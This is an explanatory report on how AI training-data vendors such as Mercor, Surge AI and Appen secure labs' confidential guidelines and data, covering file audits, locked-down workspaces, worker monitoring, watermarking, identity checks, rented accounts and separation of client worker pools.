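The vendor could send the lab a weekly list of every file on its project, with the author and the people who can open it. Alternatively, the lab could keep the whole project in its own system and control access itself. The lab would then see every file, including the tips. But it would also have to update access as hundreds of people it doesn't employ join and leave, and workers could easily identify it as the client if its name appeared on the sign-in page. For most projects the weekly list seems better, though it works only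 if the vendor knows where its own files are.

Surge AI may not have known that the Anthropic files were unrestricted. According to beSpacific, it told Business Insider that it restricted documents by project and access level "where possible". It locked the files shortly after the reporters asked about them, so it evidently could have restricted them earlier. Inc.'s article had come out several days before Business Insider's, and Scale AI's troubles had been in the news for a month, but Surge AI seems to have closed the file that Inc. asked about without finding the rest.

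### Finding open files before a reporter does

A vendor can find most of these problems by checking regularly. The steps below are for Google's software, which both companies used, but other document systems have similar settings.

1. **Make new files private.** Google's *Set general access sharing options for your organization* explains how an administrator can make new files open only to their owner, either for the whole company or for particular departments or groups. This does not close files that are already public.
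2. **List every file that outsiders can open.** Google has built-in reports on files shared outside the company, as BetterCloud, which publishes a guide to Drive sharing, points out. Check all the files and not just a sample. If 20 of 2,000 files are open, a random sample of 100 will miss every one of them about 36% of the time.
3. **Look for files that the reports miss.** A team leader may have written some guidelines in a personal account. Collect the document links that people have posted in the project's chat channels, and try each one in a browser where nobody has signed in.
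4. **Compare the groups with the payroll.** Anyone in a project's group who has not worked on it for two weeks should lose access unless a manager gives a reason. Deleting a group from the sharing menu is not enough. Google warns that files already shared with that audience stay shared until the administrator removes its members or deletes the audience itself.
5. **Check who can edit.** Most workers need only to read the guidelines. They can ask questions through a form or in a separate document, so that nobody changes a rule by accident. Give editing rights to a few named people, and have a second person approve changes to the rules.
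6. **Try to get in as someone who has left.** Create a test account, put it through the normal steps for joining and leaving a project, and then try every link it received. Record how long each one keeps working.

More frequent checks shorten the time that files stay public. If files become public at random times and each check finds all of them, a file stays public for half the interval between checks on average, which is three or four days with weekly checks and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Software can run the second step every night, leaving people to do the parts that need judgment.

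Such checks would probably have found most of the Scale AI and Surge AI files, but they would not have found copies that workers had already saved to their own accounts or computers. Google Docs lets an owner turn off downloading, printing and copying for people who can only read a file, but a worker can still take a screenshot. To prevent screenshots, a vendor has to control the computer on which the worker reads the instructions, for example through a virtual desktop.

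## Locked-down workspaces and monitoring

Many data workers use their own computers at home, where a vendor can't see who else is in the room or what happens to a file after someone saves it. The vendor can control the software people work in, watch what they do, or bring them into a guarded building.

### From a browser tab to a guarded room

The lightest arrangement is a website that workers open in an ordinary browser, using accounts that the vendor issues and can close when people leave. The vendor can also see which account opened what. Figure Eight sold a version in which the source files never left the client's own servers, according to Help Net Security's *Figure Eight Secure Data Access Solution enables compliant data annotation*. Workers need almost no setup and can start within minutes. But anyone who can read a page can usually save it, take a screenshot or paste it into a chatbot.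 Even if the site disables copying, a worker can often get around the block with the browser's developer tools, which show the code behind a page.

A vendor can also restrict where connections come from. *Appen Verifies a Global Contractor Workforce for a Fortune 50 Client*, a case study by Twingate, which sells network access software, describes a project with 5,000 to 6,000 contributors. The client wanted its application off the public internet, so contributors installed Twingate's software on their own computers, and the application accepted connections only from approved addresses. This makes a leaked link or stolen password much less useful, but an authorized worker can still copy whatever is on the screen.

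Monitoring software on the worker's own computer typically logs activity and takes occasional screenshots. It mostly deters leaks and doesn't block them. A worker who knows the software may capture the screen will hesitate to open a rival lab's chatbot beside the guidelines, but can still photograph the guidelines with a phone. Workers also have to let the vendor monitor a computer that may hold their bank statements and family photographs.

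The vendor or lab owns a managed laptop and controls which programs run on it. It can also block USB drives and outside websites, and erase the laptop remotely. These controls prevent most digital copying, but a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone. The worker also has to wait for the laptop to be delivered and look after a second computer. At $800 each, laptops for 1,000 people would cost $800,000, and they might arrive after a project as short as Katya's had ended, so they suit long projects with a stable team.

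A virtual desktop gives the vendor similar control without shipping anything. In *Secure Remote Workspace*, a patent application from Figure Eight, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe how one could work:

1. The worker registers with a photo or video of their face and installs a customized browser.
2. At each sign-in, the system can compare the worker's face with the one on file, and it can repeat the check during the session.
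3. The browser opens a remote desktop, which accepts connections from no other program.
4. A second restricted browser starts inside the remote desktop, and nothing else can run there. The worker labels data in it, with copying, downloading, email and disk access turned off.
5. The system records what the worker does, and ends the session after, for example, 15 minutes of inactivity.

An application describes a design, so a product based on it may leave parts out. Appen, which owns Figure Eight, launched its Secure Workspace product in December 2019 and claimed that security levels in workers' homes would "mirror those found in a secure facility" (Appen, 2019).

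No software on a server can stop a worker from pointing a phone at the screen, so that claim goes too far. Sigma's *Designing secure facilities for sensitive data annotation* raises a similar objection to remote work in general, that people on personal machines can easily take screenshots or accidentally show data to someone else in the room. Sigma is a vendor that runs secure buildings, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right that a remote vendor doesn't control the room.

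Sigma set up one such building in ten weeks for a consumer hardware maker that wanted its users' data labeled in eight languages. Annotators showed a badge, passed a biometric check, left their phones and other belongings in lockers and walked through a metal detector. Guards checked the annotators again as they left. The computers had restricted internet access, and the guidelines and chat software worked only inside the building. Sigma's *Trusted experts in secure data annotation* also lists separate work areas for each project and polarized filters that make monitors hard to read from the side. Workers have to live within commuting distance.

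| Workspace | Saving or pasting material elsewhere | Screenshots | Phone photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tool | Usually possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monitored personal computer | Possible, but may leave a record | Possible, but may leave a record | Possible |
| Managed laptop | Mostly blocked | Vendor can block them | Possible |
| Virtual desktop | Blocked, though a worker can retype text | Often possible from the worker's own computer | Possible |
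| Supervised room | Blocked | Of little use, since the file can't leave | Very difficult |

None of these arrangements stops workers from repeating what they remember. The arrangements also give little protection against an intruder who gets into the vendor's servers, which hold all the material when workers use virtual desktops.

### Marks that identify an account

A vendor that can't prevent screenshots can make them traceable. Pang and colleagues describe software that covers each page with a transparent overlay containing a mark generated from the worker's user ID. The mark can be visible, such as "JohnSmith734" across a photograph of aircraft, or hidden, such as a changed pixel that people don't notice. For recordings, the software can add background noise or a sound too high for most people to hear.

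A visible watermark warns workers before they leak anything, but they can crop it out, and it may cover something they need to see to label the data. A random code is better than the worker's name because a leaked screenshot then identifies the worker to the vendor but not to strangers. Hidden watermarks are harder to remove on purpose but easier to destroy by accident. A phone photo of the screen can lose a one-pixel change, and compressing a recording can remove a very high-pitched sound. Retyping the text removes any watermark overlaid on it.

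A vendor can trace leaked guidelines by giving each worker a copy with slightly different wording, since the differences survive retyping. If it picks ten places in the document and writes two equivalent phrases for each, it has 2^10, or 1,024, versions, enough to give each of 1,000 workers a different one. If the whole document leaks unchanged, the vendor can identify the account it came from. If a newspaper quotes a passage containing three of the ten places, the vendor can narrow the source to about 125 workers. Two workers who compared copies would find about five differences and could combine phrases from both copies to hide the source. The paired phrases must mean exactly the same thing, or workers will grade by different rules.

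Even without marks, access logs can show who opened a leaked prompt.

Marks and logs identify an account, but somebody else may have used it, so a vendor should check where the sign-in came from before accusing the account's owner. Marks and logs also expose a worker who reports wrongdoing as easily as one who sells rubrics. A vendor that lets workers take documents to a regulator, as the narrow NDA proposed earlier would, should promise not to use marks to identify those who do.

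### What Mercor's rules protect

Mercor's detailed published rules for its workers' computers show how one vendor combines these controls. Mercor gives workers an email address ending in @mercor.expert and a login through Okta, a single sign-on service, which opens Slack, Google Workspace and other tools. This protects clients' secrets by making access easier to end. But to start the time tracker, workers on the new system have to enter their Mercor address in the app and then their personal address on Okta's page, and Mercor acknowledges that this confuses most of them.

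Nearly every Mercor contract requires Insightful, a third-party time tracker. Workers install it on their own computers and start a timer when they begin work. While the timer runs, Insightful records their time, a small number of screenshots an hour and signs of activity. These records determine pay on hourly contracts and help verify the work on contracts paid by the task. Insightful doesn't run on Chromebooks, tablets or phones, so people who have only those devices can't work on Mercor's projects.

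Insightful seems to do more to check hours than to protect secrets. Insightful's own *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* credits it with preventing up to $9 million of fraud a week at Mercor, or about $300 for each of Mercor's 30,000 contractors. That figure is probably generous, since it comes from the seller. The account describes capping hours, catching "mouse jigglers" that fake activity, and letting labs verify that work is genuine, but it doesn't mention leaks.

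Occasional screenshots are also better at catching habits than single acts. Suppose the program takes six screenshots an hour at random moments, and a worker has a forbidden chatbot open for two minutes of each hour. The chance that at least one screenshot shows it is

1 − (1 − 2/60)^6,

or about 18% in any one hour. Over 20 hours it rises to about 98%. Someone who copies the guidelines once, in two minutes, therefore has an 82% chance of escaping notice. They could also stop the timer first, unless the documents close when it stops.

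Screenshots are a risk to the client too, because each one that shows a project is another copy of the client's material. Workers suing over the 2026 break-in at Mercor allege that the stolen data may have included screenshots from Insightful, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the suit.

Since July 17, 2026, Mercor has also blocked sign-ins through virtual private networks (VPNs), proxies and similar services, which hide where a user is connecting from. Workers have to use an ordinary home or mobile connection and turn off Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which many subscribers have on without realizing it. Mercor may pause the contract of someone who signs in through a VPN, though in some cases the worker can restore it by passing a network check. It grants no individual exceptions. If a project needs a VPN, workers sign in without it and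 turn it on only inside that project's tools.

The VPN block is probably most useful for checking identity. Twingate reports that some of Appen's contributors shared logins, opened second accounts to get around task limits or used VPNs to seem eligible for work in another country. The block makes these tricks easier to notice. It also hinders an intruder who has a stolen password, although a determined one can route traffic through somebody's home connection. It doesn't stop a genuine worker from copying a rubric. It also burdens people with good reasons to use a VPN, such as those whose government watches or censors the internet. Mercor's refusal to make exceptions is harsh on them, but an impostor could give the same reason, and support staff would have trouble telling the two apart.

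### Keeping the work away from other AI tools

Vendors ban outside AI tools partly to prevent leaks and partly because a lab that pays for human judgment doesn't want a model's judgment instead. A chatbot running on the lab's own servers would solve only the problem of leaks.

Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* allows workers to use ChatGPT and similar models to correct grammar and lightly adjust phrasing, but not to evaluate a model's answers, write justifications or predict what code will do. It cites accuracy and original thinking as reasons and does not mention confidentiality. Mercor's security rules, however, forbid posting confidential material in third-party tools. A worker who uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a critique of an unreleased model could therefore break the security rules while following the usage policy.

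Cox (2026) reported in September, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that some OpenAI projects have stricter rules. One internal document bars people who review other contractors' work from using any AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. It also bars them from using AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. As a side effect, the detector ban keeps workers' text away from the companies that run the detectors.

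Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. Nobody has published a count of the dismissals.

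Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. According to the document, they should judge the overall pattern and not reveal what made them suspicious, because workers could then hide it. This secrecy also makes it hard for honest workers to defend themselves. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 workers use AI, and that reviewers catch 60% of them but wrongly accuse 2% of the other 9,000. Of the 780 workers accused, 180 would be innocent, or almost a quarter.

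iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* promises that workers it removes for using language models can appeal with additional information. An appeal would be more useful if the vendor saved drafts as people typed, so that an accused worker could show how an answer developed. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example in Slack and ask, "Is this AI?" This may help them judge, but it also shows one worker's answer to everyone in the channel, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work.

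Technical blocks may have only a modest effect. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 720 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, to summarize medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that 27.6% used AI when nothing discouraged it. Blocking copy and paste reduced this to 24.1%, a direct request not to use AI reduced it to 24.0%, and the two together reduced it to 15.8%. The request also reduced the number of important keywords kept, even in summaries that seemed to be human work. Today a worker can also photograph a prompt and let a chatbot on their phone read it, so blocking copy and paste may now achieve less.

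*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimated, from surveys of 250 people in mid-2025, that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific used AI, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the data. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 people they asked to avoid it, but the rate there was already so low that the request may have made little difference. If expert data work is similar, a vendor can reduce AI use more by choosing where it recruits than by disabling the clipboard.

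Both studies also found that copying and pasting was a useful sign of AI use. A vendor that blocks it loses that evidence, which makes any remaining AI use harder to detect. It may be better to allow pasting within the workspace, block it to and from other programs, and log the attempts. The vendor could also provide a grammar checker that sends no text outside, so that workers writing in a second language have one less reason to use their phones.

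### Privacy, and what vendors say in reply

A screenshot of a personal computer captures whatever is on the screen, such as a message from a doctor that pops up during a task. Mercor replies that Insightful doesn't access personal files or applications unless workers open them while the timer is running, and that monitoring protects honest experts by confirming the work and hours are theirs. According to Insightful's *Computer Monitoring Software*, the program doesn't record keystrokes. It can run in a visible mode that shows workers the same data as their managers, but Insightful also sells a silent installation for company machines.

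Mercor's reply is partly fair, since workers install the program themselves and control the timer. But it answers concerns about deliberate browsing better than concerns about pop-up messages, and workers who object to the program have to give up nearly all of Mercor's projects. The reply also leaves open who else sees the records. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Mercor denies wrongdoing.

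Labs that employ data workers directly have faced the same objection. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance* relays a report that xAI told the people who train its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker, even if they had only a personal computer. xAI later told them they could wait. A company laptop would remove much of the objection, because a machine used only for work holds little private material.

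Monitoring can also distort the work. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, interviewed 14 workers at Appen's site in Cavite in the Philippines, surveyed 129 and gathered evidence from managers. Some projects there measured "tool time", which counted people as idle after two minutes without activity. One worker said annotators asked colleagues to touch their mouse for them while they went to the toilet. The measure also penalizes anyone who stops for three minutes to think about a difficult case, which a lab should want them to do.

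Appen used Time Doctor, another tracking program, on some projects at the site. By November 2024 it had turned off screen monitoring, except for people who moderated explicit content from home, and by March 2025 it had stopped using the program after discussions with Fairwork. A large vendor can therefore manage without capturing screens, though this is easier where most people work on site and managers supervise them in person.

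Under Fairwork's standard, companies should avoid excessive surveillance and collect as little data as they can. Protecting secrets rarely requires capturing a worker's whole desktop. Logs from the vendor's own systems show which account opened which file, when and from where. Twingate's records can reveal one account connecting from several places at once, but only traffic bound for Appen's network passes through Twingate, so the rest of a contributor's online activity stays private.

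A virtual desktop has a similar advantage because it can record only the work window. Video of the worker and repeated face checks lose that advantage because they let the vendor see into the worker's home. The patent application requires the worker's permission for video, but a worker who would lose the project by refusing isn't really free to say no.

### When a strict workspace is worth it

The right workspace depends largely on how much harm one photograph of the screen could do. If the screen shows real users' data, one photograph is enough to cause harm. OpenAI's filter lets through some sensitive details in ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Meta told Fortune that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that contractors working on personalization may see some.

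Such conversations belong in a supervised room if the lab can arrange one. This may be practical even for the hundreds of people OpenAI has on Project Lily, since Sigma had more than 400 annotators in its secure building about four months after starting on it. If the work has to stay remote, the lab should mask what it can and use a virtual desktop with visible marks and a low limit on how many conversations each account can open. A virtual desktop would have made it harder for the labelers in Venezuela to post the Roomba images, and marks would have shown whose account each image came from.

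Answers from an unreleased model are valuable to a rival mostly in bulk. A worker who photographs 20 of them reveals a little about the model's abilities, but training an imitation might take many thousands. At 30 seconds each, photographing 10,000 answers would take more than 83 hours, whereas a script could download them in minutes. A virtual desktop that blocks downloading and limits how many answers each account can view therefore gives most of the protection of a secure building, and the lab can still hire experts, such as lawyers, who would not relocate to work in one.

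Dangerous subject matter also justifies strict controls, but they work less well for it. A red-teamer who finds a sentence that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious can memorize it and leave with it. The lab should therefore keep the group small, choose its members carefully, and use the locked-down room mainly to stop the longer records of the model's answers from leaving.

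Concentrix, a large outsourcing company whose services include red teaming, says it offers secure facilities together with a wellbeing program for people doing sensitive work. The program matters in a secure facility because workers who spend the day on disturbing material without a phone, and can't discuss it at home, need someone in the building to talk to.

Most other work doesn't need this. For a project that collects ordinary cooking questions, a browser tool with vendor-issued accounts is enough. Stricter controls would slow workers down and reduce their privacy to protect prompts that a rival could write in an afternoon.

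## Screening workers and keeping client pools apart

Vendors check workers' identities before giving them access, because a locked-down workspace gives little protection if the person using it isn't the one the vendor hired. Some vendors also keep workers who serve one client apart from those who serve its rivals.

### From the offer to the last day

A new contractor at Mercor signs an offer letter first and can then complete the other steps in any order: the confidentiality agreement, an identity check, a background check, a phone check and, where it applies, proof of the right to work. A contractor can therefore sign the confidentiality agreement before Mercor has confirmed their identity, but can't start work until the background check clears.

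For the identity check, the worker uploads a government ID and records a short selfie video on a phone. They usually repeat this for each new offer. The background check usually takes five business days, longer than Katya's first project lasted. It can turn up a criminal record, but most people who leak a rubric probably don't have one. The delay is easier to justify for work with real users' conversations than for work on cooking questions.

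The vendor's own staff control the next step, admission to a project, and can abuse that control. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that the lead manager on Mercor's Anthropic account signed up his father and brother as expert contractors and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor fired him and recovered the money. The case was about money, but a manager who can admit relatives could as easily admit someone who wants a lab's rubrics. A vendor can make this harder by having someone outside the project also approve each admission.

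Once admitted, a worker gets accounts for the project's files and chat channels. The vendor should close these accounts on the worker's last day. Otherwise, people who leave may keep their access, as they did through Scale AI's public links. A vendor that removes a worker for breaking rules also has to keep them from coming back. Futurism reports that some contractors whom Scale AI caught submitting nonsense to a Google project returned by using a VPN. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, workers also keep several accounts in case they lose one.

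A vendor can compare new applicants' ID documents, faces and bank details with those of workers it removed, which will catch many who try to return. A match on bank details alone isn't proof, since relatives may share an account. The vendor also needs an appeal process, because face matching would otherwise make a mistaken removal permanent.

### When somebody else uses the account

The identity check doesn't show who uses an account after it is opened. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. A resident of a country with high pay rates opens an account with their own ID and phone number. Somebody elsewhere, often in Kenya, does the work through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from an ordinary home in the account owner's country. The two split the pay. When AlgorithmWatch's reporters advertised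 for workers at 40% of an account's earnings, one applicant replied that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

Account sharing defeats the NDA because the person who reads the guidelines never signed it. The lab could still bring a claim against the account's owner for sharing access, but the owner may know nothing about the project. The worker using the account may also be liable under trade secret law if they knew they had no right to the material, but the lab would have to find them first. A watermark on a leaked screenshot would also identify the account's owner instead of the worker.

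The trade in rented accounts can itself cause leaks. To prove his experience, another applicant sent AlgorithmWatch's reporters images showing the names and dates of projects he had worked on through an Italian account. He did not know who the reporters were. A rival lab could place the same advertisement and also ask applicants for guidelines.

How common this is on labs' projects is unknown. The closest available figure comes from *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021), which drew on surveys of online freelancers in general. Of those surveyed, 21% said they had hired local workers in the past week to do online work for them, had hired family or friends to do so, or had ever worked through a shared account or someone else's. Subcontracting doesn't always involve handing over an account, but either way someone the client never vetted sees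 the work. Kässi and colleagues warn that the samples were small and unrepresentative. A vendor of $80-an-hour experts might have a much lower rate.

The other evidence shows that a market for accounts exists, but not how large it is. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Scale AI's internal documents showed it had been fighting duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years. One seller told AlgorithmWatch that he got ten accounts ready for work each day, but sellers exaggerate, and some have nothing to sell. The reporters paid another seller $100 and received no account.

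Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It seems to have had some success, since a man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier did not say directly whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was the one doing the work.

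Many people who share accounts have no interest in anyone's secrets and mostly want work that the platform would otherwise refuse them. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes workers in Madagascar with good reputations who win tasks on international platforms and pass them on to relatives and friends, sometimes in their own living rooms. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) quotes a freelancer who opened an account with a friend's American phone number and bank details, and reports that others who were under 18 had used an adult's ID. A vendor that hired directly in Kenya, at rates close to what people there earn from a rented account, would remove some of the demand for shared accounts and would have the workers' signatures on confidentiality agreements.

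North Korea's scheme for placing impostors in foreign companies uses separate specialists to write resumes, sit interviews and do the work, according to Gordenker, who briefed a United Nations committee on the scheme and is cited in Fortune (2026). Software can change a speaker's accent during a live interview. Forbes reports that Mercor employees suspected North Koreans of using stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks. If a different person can pass each stage, the vendor has to check that the same face appears in the interview, in the ID check and at work.

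Mercor's repeated selfie-video checks make it harder to sell an account, because the original owner has to appear again for the next offer. Mercor also tells workers to use the same legal name for the offer, the payment service and the bank account. Neither measure does much to stop owners from renting out their accounts, because the owner can still record the video, collect the pay and send the renter a share.

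Surprise checks during work do better. Suppose an account has to show its owner's face within two minutes of a request, and the owner of a rented account can do so 70% of the time. Over five requests, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. But honest workers also miss requests, for example when they answer the door or lose their connection. If they miss 5% of requests, 23% of them will miss at least one of the five. Acting only after two misses cuts the share of honest workers flagged to about 2%, but catches only 47% of rented accounts. A miss should therefore prompt a closer look at where the account connects from rather than automatic dismissal.

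### Degrees of separation

Once a vendor has checked identities and knows who is working for each client, it can decide how strictly to separate those workers. The cheapest way is to give each project its own chat channels and file permissions, so that someone assigned only to an OpenAI project can't open Google's guidelines. A person assigned to projects for both labs might still work for both on the same day.

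A worker who is barred from working for rival labs during a project can still move to one as soon as the project ends. A waiting period delays the move. The right length depends on how quickly the material goes out of date. If a lab will release a model in four months, much of what graders know about its abilities will be public by then, so a longer wait adds little protection. Rubrics may stay useful to rivals for longer.

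A dedicated pool for one client needs its own managers and trainers, because they usually know more than any worker. A trainer who answers questions about two labs' guidelines every day could easily give one lab's workers an example from the other lab's guidelines. The strongest arrangement puts the pool in a separate company or building, but a new company that serves several labs with the same staff and servers does nothing to keep those labs apart.

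| Arrangement | What it still allows | What a lab can check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channels and permissions | One person working for two rivals on the same day | Access lists; what a test account can open |
| No work for rivals at the same time | Moving to a rival the next week | Records of who worked on what |
| Waiting period | Working for a rival through another vendor | Start and end dates of assignments |
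| Dedicated pool with its own managers | Executives and engineers who see every client's work | Staff lists; interviews with managers |
| Separate company or site | Owners who control both | Company records; a visit |

Each arrangement usually includes the ones above it, and the stricter ones are harder on workers. At Mercor, people on a paused project stay in its pool with their weekly hours set to zero. They can apply for other work, but a worker who may serve only one client would earn nothing from the vendor until that client returned. A vendor that wants exclusivity should pay for it, for example with a weekly retainer. It should also take legal advice first, since a contractor who may not work for anyone else is more likely to count as an employee.

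### What vendors promise and what labs can check

Vendors' public promises about separation are mostly vague. Mercor lets people work on several projects only with explicit approval, which depends on each project's requirements, availability and company policy. It may also withdraw an offer before onboarding because of a "conflicting assignment", which could mean work for a rival or a clash of hours. Surge AI says it restricts documents by project "where possible", but Surge decides what is possible. Sigma's promise of separate work areas for each project is more specific, and a lab can visit to check them.

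Mercor also advertises sharing as a benefit. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs the company, writes that labs and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that what Mercor learns from serving one group helps it serve the other. Mercor may still separate particular projects within that network, but a lab shouldn't assume that it has a dedicated pool of experts.

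A lab can test a vendor's promise that workers in its dedicated pool don't also work for rivals by checking the assignment histories of a random sample. If ten people in a pool of 200 also work for a rival, a sample of 30 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of them. The vendor can't show the lab these histories without revealing its other clients, so an outside auditor would have to read them and report only the number of conflicts.

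Even perfect records at one vendor don't show what its workers do for other vendors. In the surveys that Kässi and colleagues used, 48% of freelancers worked on a single platform, and the average was 1.83 platforms. The Venezuelan labeler who told Rojas about her unpaid wages worked on five. Even if two labs insist on separate pools at Mercor, the same person could still work for both, through Mercor for one and Surge AI for the other, without either vendor knowing.

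### The staffing cost

Separate pools need more people because a worker who is free in one pool can't help when another is busy. Call the average number of people busy at once the load, R. If 50 tasks arrive each hour and each takes two hours, R is 100. But tasks arrive unevenly, so a pool of exactly 100 would keep falling behind. If they arrive at random, the number of people needed at a given moment varies around R with a standard deviation of about √R. The square-root staffing rule therefore adds a margin in proportion to √R. With a margin of two standard deviations, the pool needs

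N = R + 2√R

workers. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang described the rule in the 1920s, and Halfin and Whitt gave it a rigorous basis in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981). By their formula, a large pool with this margin makes about 3% of tasks wait for a free worker.

These two examples are illustrative:

| | Load per client | Workers in separate pools | Workers in one pool | Extra for separation |
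|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clients, general work | 100 | 4 × (100 + 20) = 480 | 400 + 40 = 440 | 9% |
| 10 clients, rare specialists | 4 | 10 × (4 + 4) = 80 | 40 + 2√40 ≈ 53 | about 50% |

Isolation is cheap for large general pools but expensive for scarce experts. A vendor can usually recruit another 40 generalists, but it may be unable to find the 27 extra specialists.

Who pays for idle time depends on the contract. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). If it had to pay them 9% more to cover idle time, it would keep about 27% of revenue instead of a third. If it had to pay them 50% more, it would keep nothing. But contractors usually earn nothing while they wait for tasks, so in practice they would bear most of the cost. In the example, the specialists would be busy 50% of the time in separate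 pools, compared with about 75% in a shared one, and some would leave for steadier work.

A vendor doesn't have to give every client a separate pool. If only one of the ten clients wants its own specialists, that client needs eight, and the other nine share 36 + 2√36, or 48. The total is 56 specialists instead of 53, so the vendor can charge that client for the extra three.

The rule assumes that tasks arrive at random and must be started quickly. If a lab sends a batch and wants it back in two weeks, the vendor can spread out the work, needs less spare capacity, and loses less by separating pools. Sharing workers also saves less if every lab needs them at the same time, such as just before a round of model releases.

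### What workers take with them

Separating client pools stops files and conversations from passing between clients, but workers still remember what they learned. A lawyer who has spent six months writing rubrics for one lab knows which legal questions its model got wrong, how many criteria its reviewers liked, and which kinds of criteria graders tend to disagree on. She can use most of this at another lab without copying any text or intending to reveal anything.

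Much of what workers learn on a project is ordinary professional skill, which the law generally lets people take to their next job. A lab that pays a vendor for experienced rubric writers is asking for people who learned the job on somebody else's project, so it can't reasonably expect its own workers not to use their skills for the next lab.

The specific facts are more sensitive, and a waiting period helps protect them because people forget details and models change. But the wait is expensive. If workers spend eight weeks on a project and then wait four weeks with no other client to serve, they are available only two thirds of the time, and the vendor needs 50% more of them. It is cheaper to apply the wait only to people who saw the most, such as reviewers and trainers, and pay them for it.

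### Mercor's clients in China

The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported in November 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more clients there, including Chinese AI developers. Mercor's clients already include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and AI model developers provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, 茄子 reports.

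Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has some Chinese clients and said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes report. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, and 1% of that would be about $6 million. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

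Sales to Chinese labs are fairly common among data vendors. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Palazzolo reports that the Australian vendor Appen has also been serving more Chinese developers. A vendor can write new chemistry questions for a Chinese lab without using anything that belongs to an American lab.

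An American lab may still want stronger separation from a Chinese company than from an American rival, because it might find it harder to get evidence, win a case or enforce a judgment if the Chinese company received its rubrics. The lab would have reason to ask Mercor whether the same experts, reviewers and managers would serve both clients, and whether the new office would have access to existing projects. Separate permissions would control access to files, but keeping workers from carrying what they learned from one client to the other would take a dedicated pool with its own managers and a waiting period for those who leave it.

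A dedicated pool doesn't protect a lab from the vendor's owners. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, warns that foreign investment in American annotation companies could give competitors access to valuable data, and wants the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to watch for this. OpenAI could have had a similar worry when Meta, a domestic rival, bought into Scale AI. A lab would need limits on what investors can see and the right to leave the vendor if its ownership changes.

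A lab may be unable to get a separate pool of the scarcest experts at any price. If only five geophysicists are qualified for a project, they can't form a separate team for each client. A lab that wants to keep their work from rivals could hire one or two of them directly and pay them enough to work for nobody else.

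## Security certificates, audits and contract terms for vendors

Most of the controls described so far operate inside the vendor, where a lab can't easily check whether they work. Before sending any material, a lab can read the vendor's audit reports, write commitments into the contract and run its own tests.

### What large buyers ask for

Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance program covers suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data. They must confirm every year that they meet a list of data protection requirements, and those doing riskier work also need an independent assessment. Microsoft accepts an ISO 27001 certificate for the security part of that assessment. Google's Vendor Security Assessment Questionnaire, released as open-source software in 2016, covers web applications, infrastructure, physical security and the supplier's security and privacy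 program.

Microsoft requires more proof from suppliers where the risk is higher. Google's questionnaire can provide more detail, but it relies on the supplier's own answers. Both companies wrote for many kinds of supplier, so a lab buying data work should add questions about rented worker accounts, trainers' private notes and people who also work for rivals.

Suppliers' answers to questions about audits and certification can be very short. LiteLLM, whose software gives developers one interface to many AI models, answers in its *Data Privacy and Security* that it has a SOC 2 Type II report, available on request. It gave much the same answer in March 2026, when it was about to replace its existing certificates.

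Scale AI, Appen and iMerit have all advertised both SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, so having them does little to distinguish one large data vendor from another. A lab learns more about a vendor by reading the documents themselves.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

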